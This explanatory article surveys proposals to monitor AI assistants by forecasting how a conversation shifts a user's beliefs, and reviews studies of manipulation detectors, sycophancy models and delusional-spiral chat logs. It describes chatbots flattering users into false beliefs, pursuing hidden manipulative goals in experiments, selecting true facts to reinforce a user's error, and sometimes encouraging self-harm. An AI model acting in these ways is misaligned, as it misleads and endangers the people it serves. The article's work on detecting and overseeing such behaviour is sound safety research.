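# Monitoring AI assistants by their predicted effects on users

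## What does it mean to monitor an assistant by its effects on users?

Effect-based monitoring is a proposed way of overseeing AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An automated system predicts how a conversation will change the user, especially what they will come to believe, and flags the conversation if the predicted change looks harmful. The companies that run assistants already screen conversations automatically, but mainly for forbidden content or signs that a user is in danger, so they can miss a conversation that leaves someone with a badly mistaken belief.

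### Where a monitor sits

A runtime monitor is an automated system that examines an assistant's conversations while the assistant is in use and can trigger an action. The assistant is a large language model that generates replies to a user's messages. A classifier, often a second language model, takes the message, the reply or the whole conversation so far as input and outputs a label or a score. If the score crosses a threshold, the monitor triggers the action.

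*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how it monitors conversations with classifiers. These are versions of Claude, each set up to detect a particular type of policy violation, and several can run at once during the main conversation. When one flags a violation, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that the assistant receives along with the user's words). In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the assistant from replying at all. After a pattern of violations, Anthropic can warn the user or, at worst, close the account. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models handle text), so Anthropic has to limit the computation they use while also keeping them from interfering with harmless conversations. Both requirements would be harder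 to meet with a monitor that had to process a long conversation from the beginning every time it made a forecast.

### Three kinds of monitor, two conversations

A content-based monitor flags a conversation because of what somebody says in it, judged against a written policy or a list of manipulative tactics. For example, OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. A user-state monitor flags signs of the user's present condition, such as suicidal intent or delusion, regardless of the cause. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an example, an update meant to pick up subtle or evolving cues that a risk is emerging. An effect-based monitor flags a conversation because of the change it predicts the conversation will cause in the user.

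Two invented conversations pull these apart.

A retired engineer asks an assistant why the speed of light is the same for every observer. He gets a good answer, then suggests that light might tire on long journeys and that the textbooks have missed it. The assistant calls the idea original and helps him put it into equations. Over the course of two hundred messages, it tidies his notation, suggests a title, compares him with outsiders who turned out to be right, and drafts a letter to a journal. By the end, he is certain that he has overturned modern physics. He never asked for anything dangerous, and no sentence in the replies breaks any policy. Read alone, each reply is the sort of encouragement a kind teacher might give.

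A novelist writing a book set in a plague city asks an assistant for a vile leaflet accusing the town's foreigners of poisoning the wells. The assistant writes one, and she asks for more venom. She pastes the third draft into her book, but she never believes any of the accusations.

A content-based monitor that enforces a hate speech policy may well flag the novelist, and it will not flag the engineer. If the policy exempts fiction and the classifier applies the exemption correctly, the monitor will flag neither. That is the best result such a policy can give here, and it still misses that the engineer was convinced of nonsense. A monitor with flattery on its list of tactics could do better on the engineer, but it would also flag a student whose idea was good, since the praise might read exactly the same.

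The novelist shows no signs that would justify a flag from a user-state monitor. The engineer is a harder case because he is cheerful, coherent and busy for most of the conversation. The first sign of delusion comes when he writes that he has stopped sleeping and that his wife refuses to see what he has found, and by then he already firmly holds the belief. The same monitor would also flag a man who already had the delusion when the conversation began, even if the assistant was patiently talking him out of it.

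An effect-based monitor would forecast how a conversation will affect the user. After message forty, for example, it would estimate how strongly the engineer will believe at the end that he has found an error the whole profession missed. It would flag the conversation if the difference from what he believed at the start was large. The novelist's beliefs don't change, however foul the leaflet is, so the monitor wouldn't flag that conversation. It gets both cases right, but only because we invented them and know what each person believes. A working monitor would have little more than the text to go on, and someone who believes what the leaflet says could claim to be writing a novel.

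*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) describes a real counterpart to the engineer: Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over some 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. This was a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce an increasingly false belief. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Those tools include classifiers for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. According to the news site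 Futurism, they flagged more than 85 percent of the chatbot's messages for "unwavering agreement".

These classifiers are content-based because they score what the chatbot says, so the Brooks case is evidence that content checks can detect a spiral. It is weaker evidence that they would work as an alarm. Adler knew the outcome before he ran them, and the score for one disastrous transcript doesn't show how often harmless conversations get the same score.

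### Belief shift

The quantity to forecast is belief shift, which is a person's rating of a statement after a conversation minus their rating before it, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose the engineer rates the statement "I have found an error in relativity that physicists missed" at 15 beforehand and 85 afterwards. His signed shift is 85 − 15 = +70. Another man with the same idea starts at 80, talks to a more sceptical assistant and finishes at 10, a signed shift of −70. The two men's average signed shift is zero, but their average absolute shift, which ignores the minus sign, is 70.

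Real data show the same divergence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports an average absolute shift of about 16 points across 1,035 conversations, but a median signed shift near zero. The signed figure alone might suggest that the conversations had very little effect. The absolute figure ignores direction, so someone who fell into a delusion gets the same score as someone who came out of one.

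The sign of the effect also needs a convention. Shen and colleagues subtract one rating from the other, so a positive number means more agreement with the statement. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot that had a manipulative goal, a positive number means movement towards that goal, whichever end of the scale the goal is at.

Measuring how much a user's belief changed does not establish that the conversation caused the change. That requires a baseline, which is what the user would have come to believe without this conversation or with a different source. If the engineer would have talked himself up to 60 on a web forum in the same week, the assistant contributed 25 points, not 70. Experiments can build a baseline by comparing groups. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that on-screen disclosures of a chatbot's manipulation reduced people's shift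 towards the chatbot's goal by 12.0 points relative to a control group. A single live user has no control group, so a monitor has to forecast the baseline too, or do without one.

A large shift in a user's beliefs is not necessarily harmful, because two shifts of the same size, say 30 points, can have different causes. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI agents handle a user's changing opinions across sessions, distinguishes revision, where outside evidence changes the belief, from drift, where the model's own bias changes it without any new information.

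### What else a monitor could forecast

Conversations change more than users' beliefs, and a monitor could also track changes in their confidence. Shen and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence on a separate scale, since a person can stay at 70 on a statement while growing much surer that 70 is right. The disclosures in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* substantially reduced belief shift but did not affect people's confidence.

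Another candidate is dependence on the assistant. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, model a user's relationship with an assistant as five stages, running from use as a tool (stage 0) to the displacement of human relationships (stage 4). Nobody can observe the stage directly, so their system keeps a probability for each one and updates it from cues in every new message. It then looks ahead over plans, which are sequences of reply strategies such as reinforcing companionship or maintaining boundaries. A strategy is admissible for the next reply only if at least one plan that begins with it meets this condition:

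min over θ of Pr(no harmful stage within the next L turns) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ ranges over the candidate models of how this user might react, L is how far ahead the system looks, and δ is the risk the designer will tolerate. Taking the minimum means the plan has to be safe even under the least favourable of those models. The system uses the forecast to choose a reply, whereas a monitor would use it to raise a flag. Picano and Niyato tested cue extraction on real messages but planning only on simulated users, so it remains open whether people move between the stages as the model assumes.

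An assistant can also affect users' values and actions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for three kinds of damage: distorted beliefs about reality, value judgements that are not really the user's own, and actions that do not fit the user's values. They mostly rated the potential for damage rather than actual damage, because a transcript often does not show what a person values or goes on to do.

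Belief is the best place to start because researchers can measure it. Users can rate a belief on a slider before and after a conversation in seconds, and researchers can check a forecast against those ratings. Other effects are harder to measure, since dependence may build over many sessions, most actions happen away from the screen, and a value judgement usually can't be checked against a fact. Belief also often comes before action. Sharma and colleagues found users who adopted conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated and then acted on them. However, a slider only records what people report straight after the conversation. Shen and colleagues did not follow up with their participants, so nobody knows how much of the 16-point change remained a week later.

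### Flagging, measuring and testing

The hardest use of such a forecast is flagging a single live conversation, because the forecast must be right about one person and come early enough to help. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that contain the targeted harm, recall is the share of conversations containing that harm that the monitor flags, and the base rate is the share of all conversations that contain it. Lowering the threshold for flagging will catch more harmful conversations, but it will usually flag more harmless ones too. When the base rate is very low, most flagged conversations can easily be harmless.

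A company could also use forecasts to measure a whole service, and these forecasts can be less accurate. If overestimates and underestimates balance, they largely cancel out over a million conversations. The company could then learn that the new version of its assistant moves people's views on vaccines further than the old version did, without knowing which users moved. Averaging over more conversations does not remove a consistent error in one direction. The study by Sharma and colleagues measured a service at this scale, although it rates potential and does not forecast a shift in points. It covered one week of traffic in December 2025 and produced rates and anonymous descriptions of recurring patterns. Anthropic says that no researcher saw a specific person's conversation.

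The last use is testing a model before release, which is the easiest to do well because the developer doesn't have to rely on forecasts alone. It can pay volunteers to talk to the new model, have a control group talk to the old one, and compare the two groups' slider ratings. Existing release tests don't do this. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, but the test it describes checks whether the model's replies contain content that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment disallow, and doesn't measure how users react.

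### Where the proposal comes from

The idea grew out of research on recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post. A recommender rewarded for clicks can get more of them by showing people what they like, or by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Picano and Niyato place their work in this line of research, and they cite earlier studies that estimate the shifts in preference a recommender causes and penalise the system for them.

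In 2026, Shen and colleagues explicitly called for monitoring chat assistants by their effects on users. They had found that existing manipulation detectors barely tracked how far people's beliefs moved, and concluded that safety work should turn from detecting tactics to "belief impact auditing". *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a modelling study of how users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs, makes a similar recommendation that safeguards should detect and interrupt gradual escalation across many turns as well as single bad messages. An audit is ordinarily a periodic check on a service. Raising an alarm during one person's conversation is a bigger step and requires much more evidence.

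As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any company runs a full effect-based monitor, one that forecasts how a live conversation will change the user and acts on the forecast. Companies keep much of their safety work private, so such a monitor may exist. When Anthropic presented the study of 1.5 million conversations in January 2026, it wrote that its safeguards worked "primarily at the individual exchange level" and might miss harms that build up across exchanges and over time.

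## Why might checking the content of messages not be enough?

The invented examples of the novelist and the engineer show that a message's wording can be a poor guide to its effect. To find out how often this happens in real conversations, researchers have to record both what a chatbot wrote and what people believed afterwards.

### Do manipulation detectors track changes of belief?

The most direct test is PUPPET, the experiment that produced the 16-point average shift Shen and colleagues reported. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. The investing statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The participant then discussed the question with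 OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges and rated the statement again.

Participants did not know what instructions the chatbot had. The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions and assigned them at random. Two had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user, such as making them dependent on the chatbot or selling them something. Two had a hidden prosocial aim, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. In the other two, the chatbot had no hidden aim and gave balanced pros and cons. In one version of each pair, the chatbot tailored its replies to the participant's personality, values and circumstances, and in the other it kept them generic.

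The four versions with a hidden aim also received a menu of three tactics before every reply: an emotional appeal, such as guilt or flattery; a trick of framing or attention, such as false scarcity; and a form of social pressure. The chatbot could use one or none. It therefore had many chances to use the tactics that manipulation detectors look for, and the harmful aims roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief.

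Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation and persuasion. They compared the scores with each participant's absolute belief shift. A correlation of 1 would mean that higher scores always went with larger shifts, and 0 would mean that the scores did not help predict the shifts.

| What the prompt scores | Correlation with absolute belief shift |
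|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Manipulation, with a prompt designed for courtroom dialogue | 0.039 |
| Deception | 0.007 |
| Truthfulness, authenticity and fairness, averaged | −0.021 |
| Mental manipulation, with a prompt designed for film dialogue | −0.022 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a correlation that chance could not easily explain, and it accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in how far people moved. It is also the least like a detector, since it records a general impression of how persuasive the chatbot was rather than the presence of any particular tactic.

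Shen and colleagues stress that the detectors may still be good at finding tactics. Spotting a guilt trip in a transcript is a different task from predicting whether it worked, and the experiment tested only the prediction. The design also made high correlations hard to get. Absolute shift measures how far people moved but not in which direction, so it includes people who saw through a sales pitch and moved the other way. Two of the six versions were neutral, and people can change their minds after a balanced conversation with no tactic to detect. Slider ratings are also noisy, because few people would pick exactly the same number twice even if nothing had changed.

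GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.46 when the researchers had it forecast the shift in belief itself from the transcript and the participant's first rating. The detectors therefore missed information that was at least partly available, and their near-zero figures don't show that a transcript is uninformative about belief.

### More manipulation, similar results

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Google DeepMind, varied how manipulative the chatbot was. It separately measured how often the model's replies contained manipulative cues and how often people ended up believing or doing what the model promoted. Its nine experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on topics in public policy, finance and health.

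About a third of the participants talked to a version of the AI with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. Another third talked to a version with the same hidden goal but no instructions to use those cues. The researchers had told this version not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest read a set of one-sided flip cards instead of talking to an AI. In the policy experiments, a participant might rate their support for police use of live facial recognition, discuss it for at least five exchanges, and rate it again. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus.

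A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and maligning another group. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies from the version with manipulative instructions, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the version without them.

The two chatbots differed much less in their effects on participants. Among people who initially opposed the chatbot's position, about 49 percent switched sides after talking to the more manipulative version and 46 percent after talking to the other, compared with 31 percent of those who read the cards. The differences between the two chatbots in switching sides, strengthened opinions, petitions and donations were not statistically significant. A monitor that counted cues would have flagged the more manipulative chatbot more than three times as often as the other, although the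 two changed minds at about the same rate.

Some cues were even associated with less persuasion. Participants were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made. The chatbot may also have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

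Manipulative instructions did, however, have a larger effect on some health and finance choices. In the health experiments, where people chose between two invented food supplements, 55 percent switched after the version with manipulative instructions and 41 percent after the version without them. In finance, manipulative instructions did more to strengthen people's existing choices. The researchers had validated their cue detector only on policy conversations and did not count cues in the other two areas, so nobody knows whether extra cues explain these results. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A count of cues therefore means different things depending on the subject and the reader.

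### A spiral made of true statements

Unlike the chatbots in both experiments, the retired engineer's chatbot had no agenda and simply kept agreeing with him. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this kind of conversation, including a version in which the chatbot never states anything false.

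The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she holds each belief with a definite probability and updates it exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about her source. She is wondering whether vaccines are dangerous. In the model they are safe, but she doesn't know that. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70 percent confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 percent chance that she says so.
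2. The chatbot privately looks up two relevant facts, which might be two headlines from that day's news.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever fact better supports what the user has just said.
4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

Suppose that if vaccines are safe, each fact about them has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger, since even a safe vaccine produces some true reports of bad reactions. If vaccines are dangerous, the chances are reversed. A fact that points towards danger is then (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. Each time the user hears such a fact, she multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each time she hears a reassuring fact, she divides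 them by 1.5.

She starts at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. After three worrying facts in a row, her odds are 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent. Once she has heard twelve more worrying facts than reassuring ones, her odds are about 130 to 1, or more than 99 percent.

With an impartial chatbot, only 40 percent of the facts she hears are worrying, so she tends to drift towards the truth. A chatbot that always selects changes this. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, it can offer a worrying fact unless both facts are reassuring, which gives a chance of 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. When she says that they are safe, it offers a worrying fact only if it has nothing else, which gives a chance of (2/5)² = 0.16. If *p* is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the overall chance that the next fact is worrying is:

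0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*

| Her confidence that vaccines are dangerous | Chance that the next fact is worrying: impartial chatbot | Chance that the next fact is worrying: selective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |

When she is 50 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, the two chatbots are equally likely to give her a worrying fact. Above about 71 percent, the selective chatbot gives her worrying facts more often than reassuring ones, so her false belief tends to strengthen itself. Three worrying facts at the start are enough to raise her confidence above that level. With these numbers, she has about a 15 percent chance of eventually becoming 99 percent sure with the selective chatbot, compared with less than 1 percent with the impartial one.

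Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy. The truthful chatbot caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. They also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be selecting facts to please her and estimated how often it did. She spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. True but selected facts misled her more often than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

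A monitor that checked each reply for falsehoods would find nothing wrong in any of these conversations. The only fault is a pattern across many rounds, in which the facts presented favor the view the user already leaned toward. A monitor could look for that pattern, but it would face the same difficulty as the informed user, who is still sometimes fooled even though they know exactly what to look for.

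The model proves that such a spiral is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. The user in the model has no doctor, newspaper or friend to consult, and she treats every headline as independent evidence. Real chatbots also get facts wrong, so a content check would have more errors to find.

### What builds up over a long conversation

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The histories contain 391,562 messages, which a language model labelled for 28 features. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was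 on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both write them and stay longer.

Some of the chatbot replies the researchers found would break almost any content policy. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and in about 10 percent of those cases the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Those replies should clearly be flagged, even without a prediction of what users will believe.

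The slower process is harder to see in single messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* applied a statistical model to the same group's chat histories. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do so too, and this influence fades as the conversation goes on. The model separately estimates the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on their own later messages.

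Users influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbots' earlier messages influenced their own later ones most of all. For example, a chatbot that had called a theory revolutionary tended to keep treating it that way. This influence fell by half after about two and a half more chatbot messages, but the next delusional message often arrived before the effect of the last one had worn off, so the effects accumulated. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the accumulated influence had raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold. Some conversations seemed to begin as fiction or role-play and gradually turn into real belief.

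A monitor that scores each message separately could easily miss such a change, because each reply may differ very little from the one before. But these histories can't show which patterns separate a harmful conversation from a harmless one, because every participant had a bad experience and there is no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot in much the same way without being harmed. The labels also record what people wrote, which may not be what they believed, and they are often wrong. About a third of the user messages that the language model labelled as endorsing a delusion did not do so, according to most human raters. *The Dynamics of Delusion* warns against using its labels for automated enforcement.

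Where the model could be identified, most of the conversations in these histories were with GPT-4o, so newer models might behave better. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DelusionEval*, using 589 excerpts from the histories of 18 people. They gave each newer model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another model to check that reply for 16 behaviours. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2 percent of the replies scored for it. Every newer model tested did so less often, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (15.6 percent) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.1 percent).

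Part of that improvement comes from the researchers deliberately choosing excerpts where the original chatbot had behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusional behaviour in only 50.3 percent of cases on the second attempt. Progress was also uneven, since the older GPT-4 Turbo showed it in only 32.3 percent. Newer models have since come out, so the exact figures are less useful than the study's finding about length.

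When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user 41.1 percent of the time, up from 30.0 percent. A safety test that uses only short conversations would therefore make a model look safer than it is for the people who talk to it most. But this finding is about what chatbots write, so it supports checking the content of long conversations at least as much as forecasting users' beliefs.

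In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, the clinicians Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues also call for safety tests that assess whole dialogues and record when a user's certainty begins to shift. Most current tests score only a reply or two, but they point out that people can get worse through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from others without any overtly unsafe message.

### The case for better content checks

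A company could accept all of this evidence and still decide to keep a content-based monitor that reads whole conversations, rather than forecast anyone's beliefs. The monitor might flag any conversation in which the chatbot has endorsed an implausible claim in most of its last thirty replies without raising any serious objection. That rule would probably have flagged the retired engineer's conversation long before message two hundred, and Allan Brooks's too.

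Besides reading more text, a better monitor would have to look for different things, such as missing objections, repeated praise for the same idea, or evidence that always favours the user's side. The detectors in PUPPET scored entire conversations, although short ones, and still did badly.

Rules of this kind have advantages over forecasts. A developer can read a rule and know in advance what will trigger it. Rules are easier to explain, because a reviewer can point to the thirty replies, or the assistant can tell the user which tactic it has just used. They are also easier to check, because two people can read the same passage and decide whether the rule applied, and the company can estimate its error rate without contacting users. A forecast that someone will be 40 points more confident by the end of the evening is much harder for a reviewer to check or a user to appeal, because the transcript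 doesn't contain the rating that would prove it right or wrong.

These advantages shrink as the rules require more judgment. Reviewers can usually tell whether a message contains a racial slur, but it is harder to tell whether it endorses a delusion. The human raters for *The Dynamics of Delusion* agreed with one another only moderately. Reviewers applying a rule about "implausible claims" would have the same disagreements in every review.

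Content checks are worth keeping even if forecasts turn out to work well, because they also catch misconduct that fails. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself, because it tries to get around a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds. If a chatbot lies about an investment and the user doesn't believe it, an effect-based monitor has no change in belief to flag. The company would still want to know, since the next user might believe the lie.

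Morrin and colleagues, who are clinicians, warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because two people can write very similar things in very different states. This limits any check of message content, and it equally limits a forecast of effects on the user if the forecast uses only the same transcript.

A forecast could have an advantage over a content check even when both use the same transcript. Someone has to think of a content rule before a monitor can apply it, but developers could train a forecast on people's actual ratings, and it might then pick up combinations that nobody had thought to write down. In PUPPET, the best detector scored 0.137 and the forecast scored 0.46, which suggests that forecasts can improve on content checks. However, the comparison favored the forecast, which had each person's starting rating and the exact statement in question,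 while the detectors used prompts designed for other purposes.

A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would use a forecast and a good whole-conversation content monitor on the same users, let each flag the same number of conversations, and count how many badly misled people each found.

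## How well can a model forecast a change of belief?

The PUPPET forecast that outperformed the manipulation detectors came from an ordinary language model with a short prompt. Forecasting a live conversation in the same way would take five steps:

1. Choose the belief at stake and write it as a statement that the user could rate. For the retired engineer, this might be "I have found an error in relativity that physicists missed".
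2. Estimate how strongly the user believed the statement at the start, say 15 out of 100.
3. Read the transcript, or as much of it as exists so far.
4. Predict the rating the user would give at the end, say 80.
5. Subtract the starting rating. The forecast shift is 80 − 15 = +65.

In PUPPET, the forecaster could skip the first two steps, because Shen and colleagues gave it the statement and the participant's starting rating. They prompted it to read the whole conversation, write a few sentences of reasoning and then give a whole number from 0 to 100. They tested four models this way, without training any of them for the task.

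| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 20.0 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 21.9 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 21.3 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 21.3 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

Squaring GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 gives the share of variance that its forecasts account for, which is about a fifth (0.46² ≈ 0.21). The rest includes random noise in the slider ratings, which no forecaster could predict, and real changes that GPT-4o missed.

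A forecaster that reads nothing provides a baseline for these errors. The actual shifts had a standard deviation of 22.4 points, so predicting the average shift for everyone would give a root-mean-square error of 22.4. GPT-4o's error was about 11 percent lower. The models compare less well with the baseline on mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large misses. The average size of a shift, ignoring direction, was 15.7 points, so always predicting no change would give a mean absolute error of 15.7. GPT-4o did a little better than that, DeepSeek did about the same, and Gemini and Llama did slightly worse. The models were therefore better at ranking people by how far they would move than at predicting the number of points.

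The signed errors are small, but three of the four are larger than chance would easily explain. On average, Gemini and Llama predicted final ratings that were too high, and GPT-4o predicted ratings that were too low. Shen and colleagues take GPT-4o's error as a sign that it treats people's beliefs as more stable than they are. However, its forecasts would also be too low on the agreement scale if it had exaggerated people's movement towards disagreement.

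Adding a profile of the participant, including age, income, personality and moral values, hardly helped. DeepSeek's correlation rose from 0.384 to 0.424, but the other three models' correlations changed by less than 0.01. Forecasts were most accurate when the chatbot had a harmful aim and tailored its replies to the participant, where GPT-4o's correlation reached 0.54. They were least accurate when it had a prosocial aim and tailored its replies, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion is easier to interpret. Some of this difference could be chance, because each version of the experiment had only about 170 people. For three of the models, the size of the errors did not differ reliably between versions.

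### How much came from the starting rating?

The participant's true starting rating alone is enough to infer a good deal about the shift, but a deployed monitor would not have it. Someone who starts at 97 can rise by only 3 points but can fall by 97. Because slider ratings are noisy, people who pick an extreme number the first time also tend to pick a less extreme one the second time, an effect called regression to the mean.

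A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If the ratings are equally spread out before and after the conversation, the correlation between starting rating and shift is:

−(standard deviation of the shifts) ÷ (2 × standard deviation of the ratings)

The standard deviation of the shifts was 22.4. If the standard deviation of the ratings was 28, an illustrative figure, the correlation between people's starting ratings and their shifts would be −22.4 ÷ 56 = −0.40. A rule that predicted a fall for everyone who started high and a rise for everyone who started low would therefore achieve a correlation of 0.40 without using the conversations at all, which is nearly as good as GPT-4o's 0.46.

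This doesn't prove that the language models used such a rule. To find out how much they learned from the conversations, researchers would need to compare them with a forecast made from the starting rating alone, which Shen and colleagues do not report. The dataset is public, so anyone could run three checks:

- Fit a line that predicts the final rating from the starting rating, using half of the participants, and test it on the other half.
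- Give the language models the same prompt without the transcript.
- Give them the transcript of a different participant who rated the same statement.

If the forecasts are much better with the right transcript, the models are learning something from the conversation.

Some scoring methods include a baseline. *Change My View?* (2026) asks a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the author of an online post is to change their opinion, then converts the rating to a probability, so a 7 becomes (7 − 1) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.67. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these probabilities and the outcomes, counting a change as 1 and no change as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.67 scores 0.11 if the author changes their mind and 0.44 if they don't. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over a forecaster that always gives the overall share of people who change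 their minds. PUPPET's correlations would be easier to interpret with a similar comparison.

The PUPPET models also read each conversation to the end. If a participant's last message was "You've convinced me, I'll open an account tonight", the model was recognising a change that had already happened. The user's messages do contain useful information. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who more often went along with the manipulative chatbot tended to move further towards its goal (correlation 0.28), while conversation length made no detectable difference. A monitor that has to decide after message forty won't have the later replies. Researchers could measure how much accuracy this loses by cutting each PUPPET transcript off after two or three exchanges and repeating the forecast.

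Agreement at the end of a transcript can also mislead a forecaster, because the chatbot may have changed its position rather than the user. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) had 266 people read an opposing statement or debate a controversial topic with a chatbot. Participants' opinions barely changed, but the chatbots' positions moved substantially towards the participants'. A forecaster that assumed the narrowing gap meant the user had been persuaded would have been wrong about most of these people.

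### Newer models without the starting belief

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested models that had to infer each person's starting belief. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated each participant from a profile of their demographics and personality.

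When the models had the participant's true starting view, five of the six showed no systematic error in either direction, but they were still often wrong about individuals. GPT-5 Mini's average signed error was 0.01 points, yet its answers differed from the real ones by an average of 0.82 points. That is a large error on a five-point scale, though it would matter much less to a company measuring a whole service. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by an average of 0.64 points.

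All six models failed when they had to guess people's starting views from their profiles. They predicted extreme opinions for too few people, and these errors carried over into their predictions of the final views. Leaving out demographics and personality had no consistent effect on accuracy, which matches PUPPET's finding about profiles. In the human data, these traits were also only weakly related to how much people's views changed.

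The models also changed their views more often than real participants did, but by smaller amounts. A monitor with this bias would predict small shifts for many users who don't change and underestimate the few large shifts, which are the most important to detect.

Unlike the models in this test, a monitor could read what the user wrote. The engineer's opening messages show that he is curious about relativity and doesn't yet claim to have refuted it. A monitor would learn much less from his age and personality scores. Pohl and colleagues did not test estimates based on a person's own messages, so their result is mainly evidence against using a profile to fill in what the monitor doesn't know about a user.

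*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) reports similarly weak results on real online arguments. It used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models, playing the poster, judged each reply separately. They were wrong between 41 and 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the real posters, with a kappa of 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

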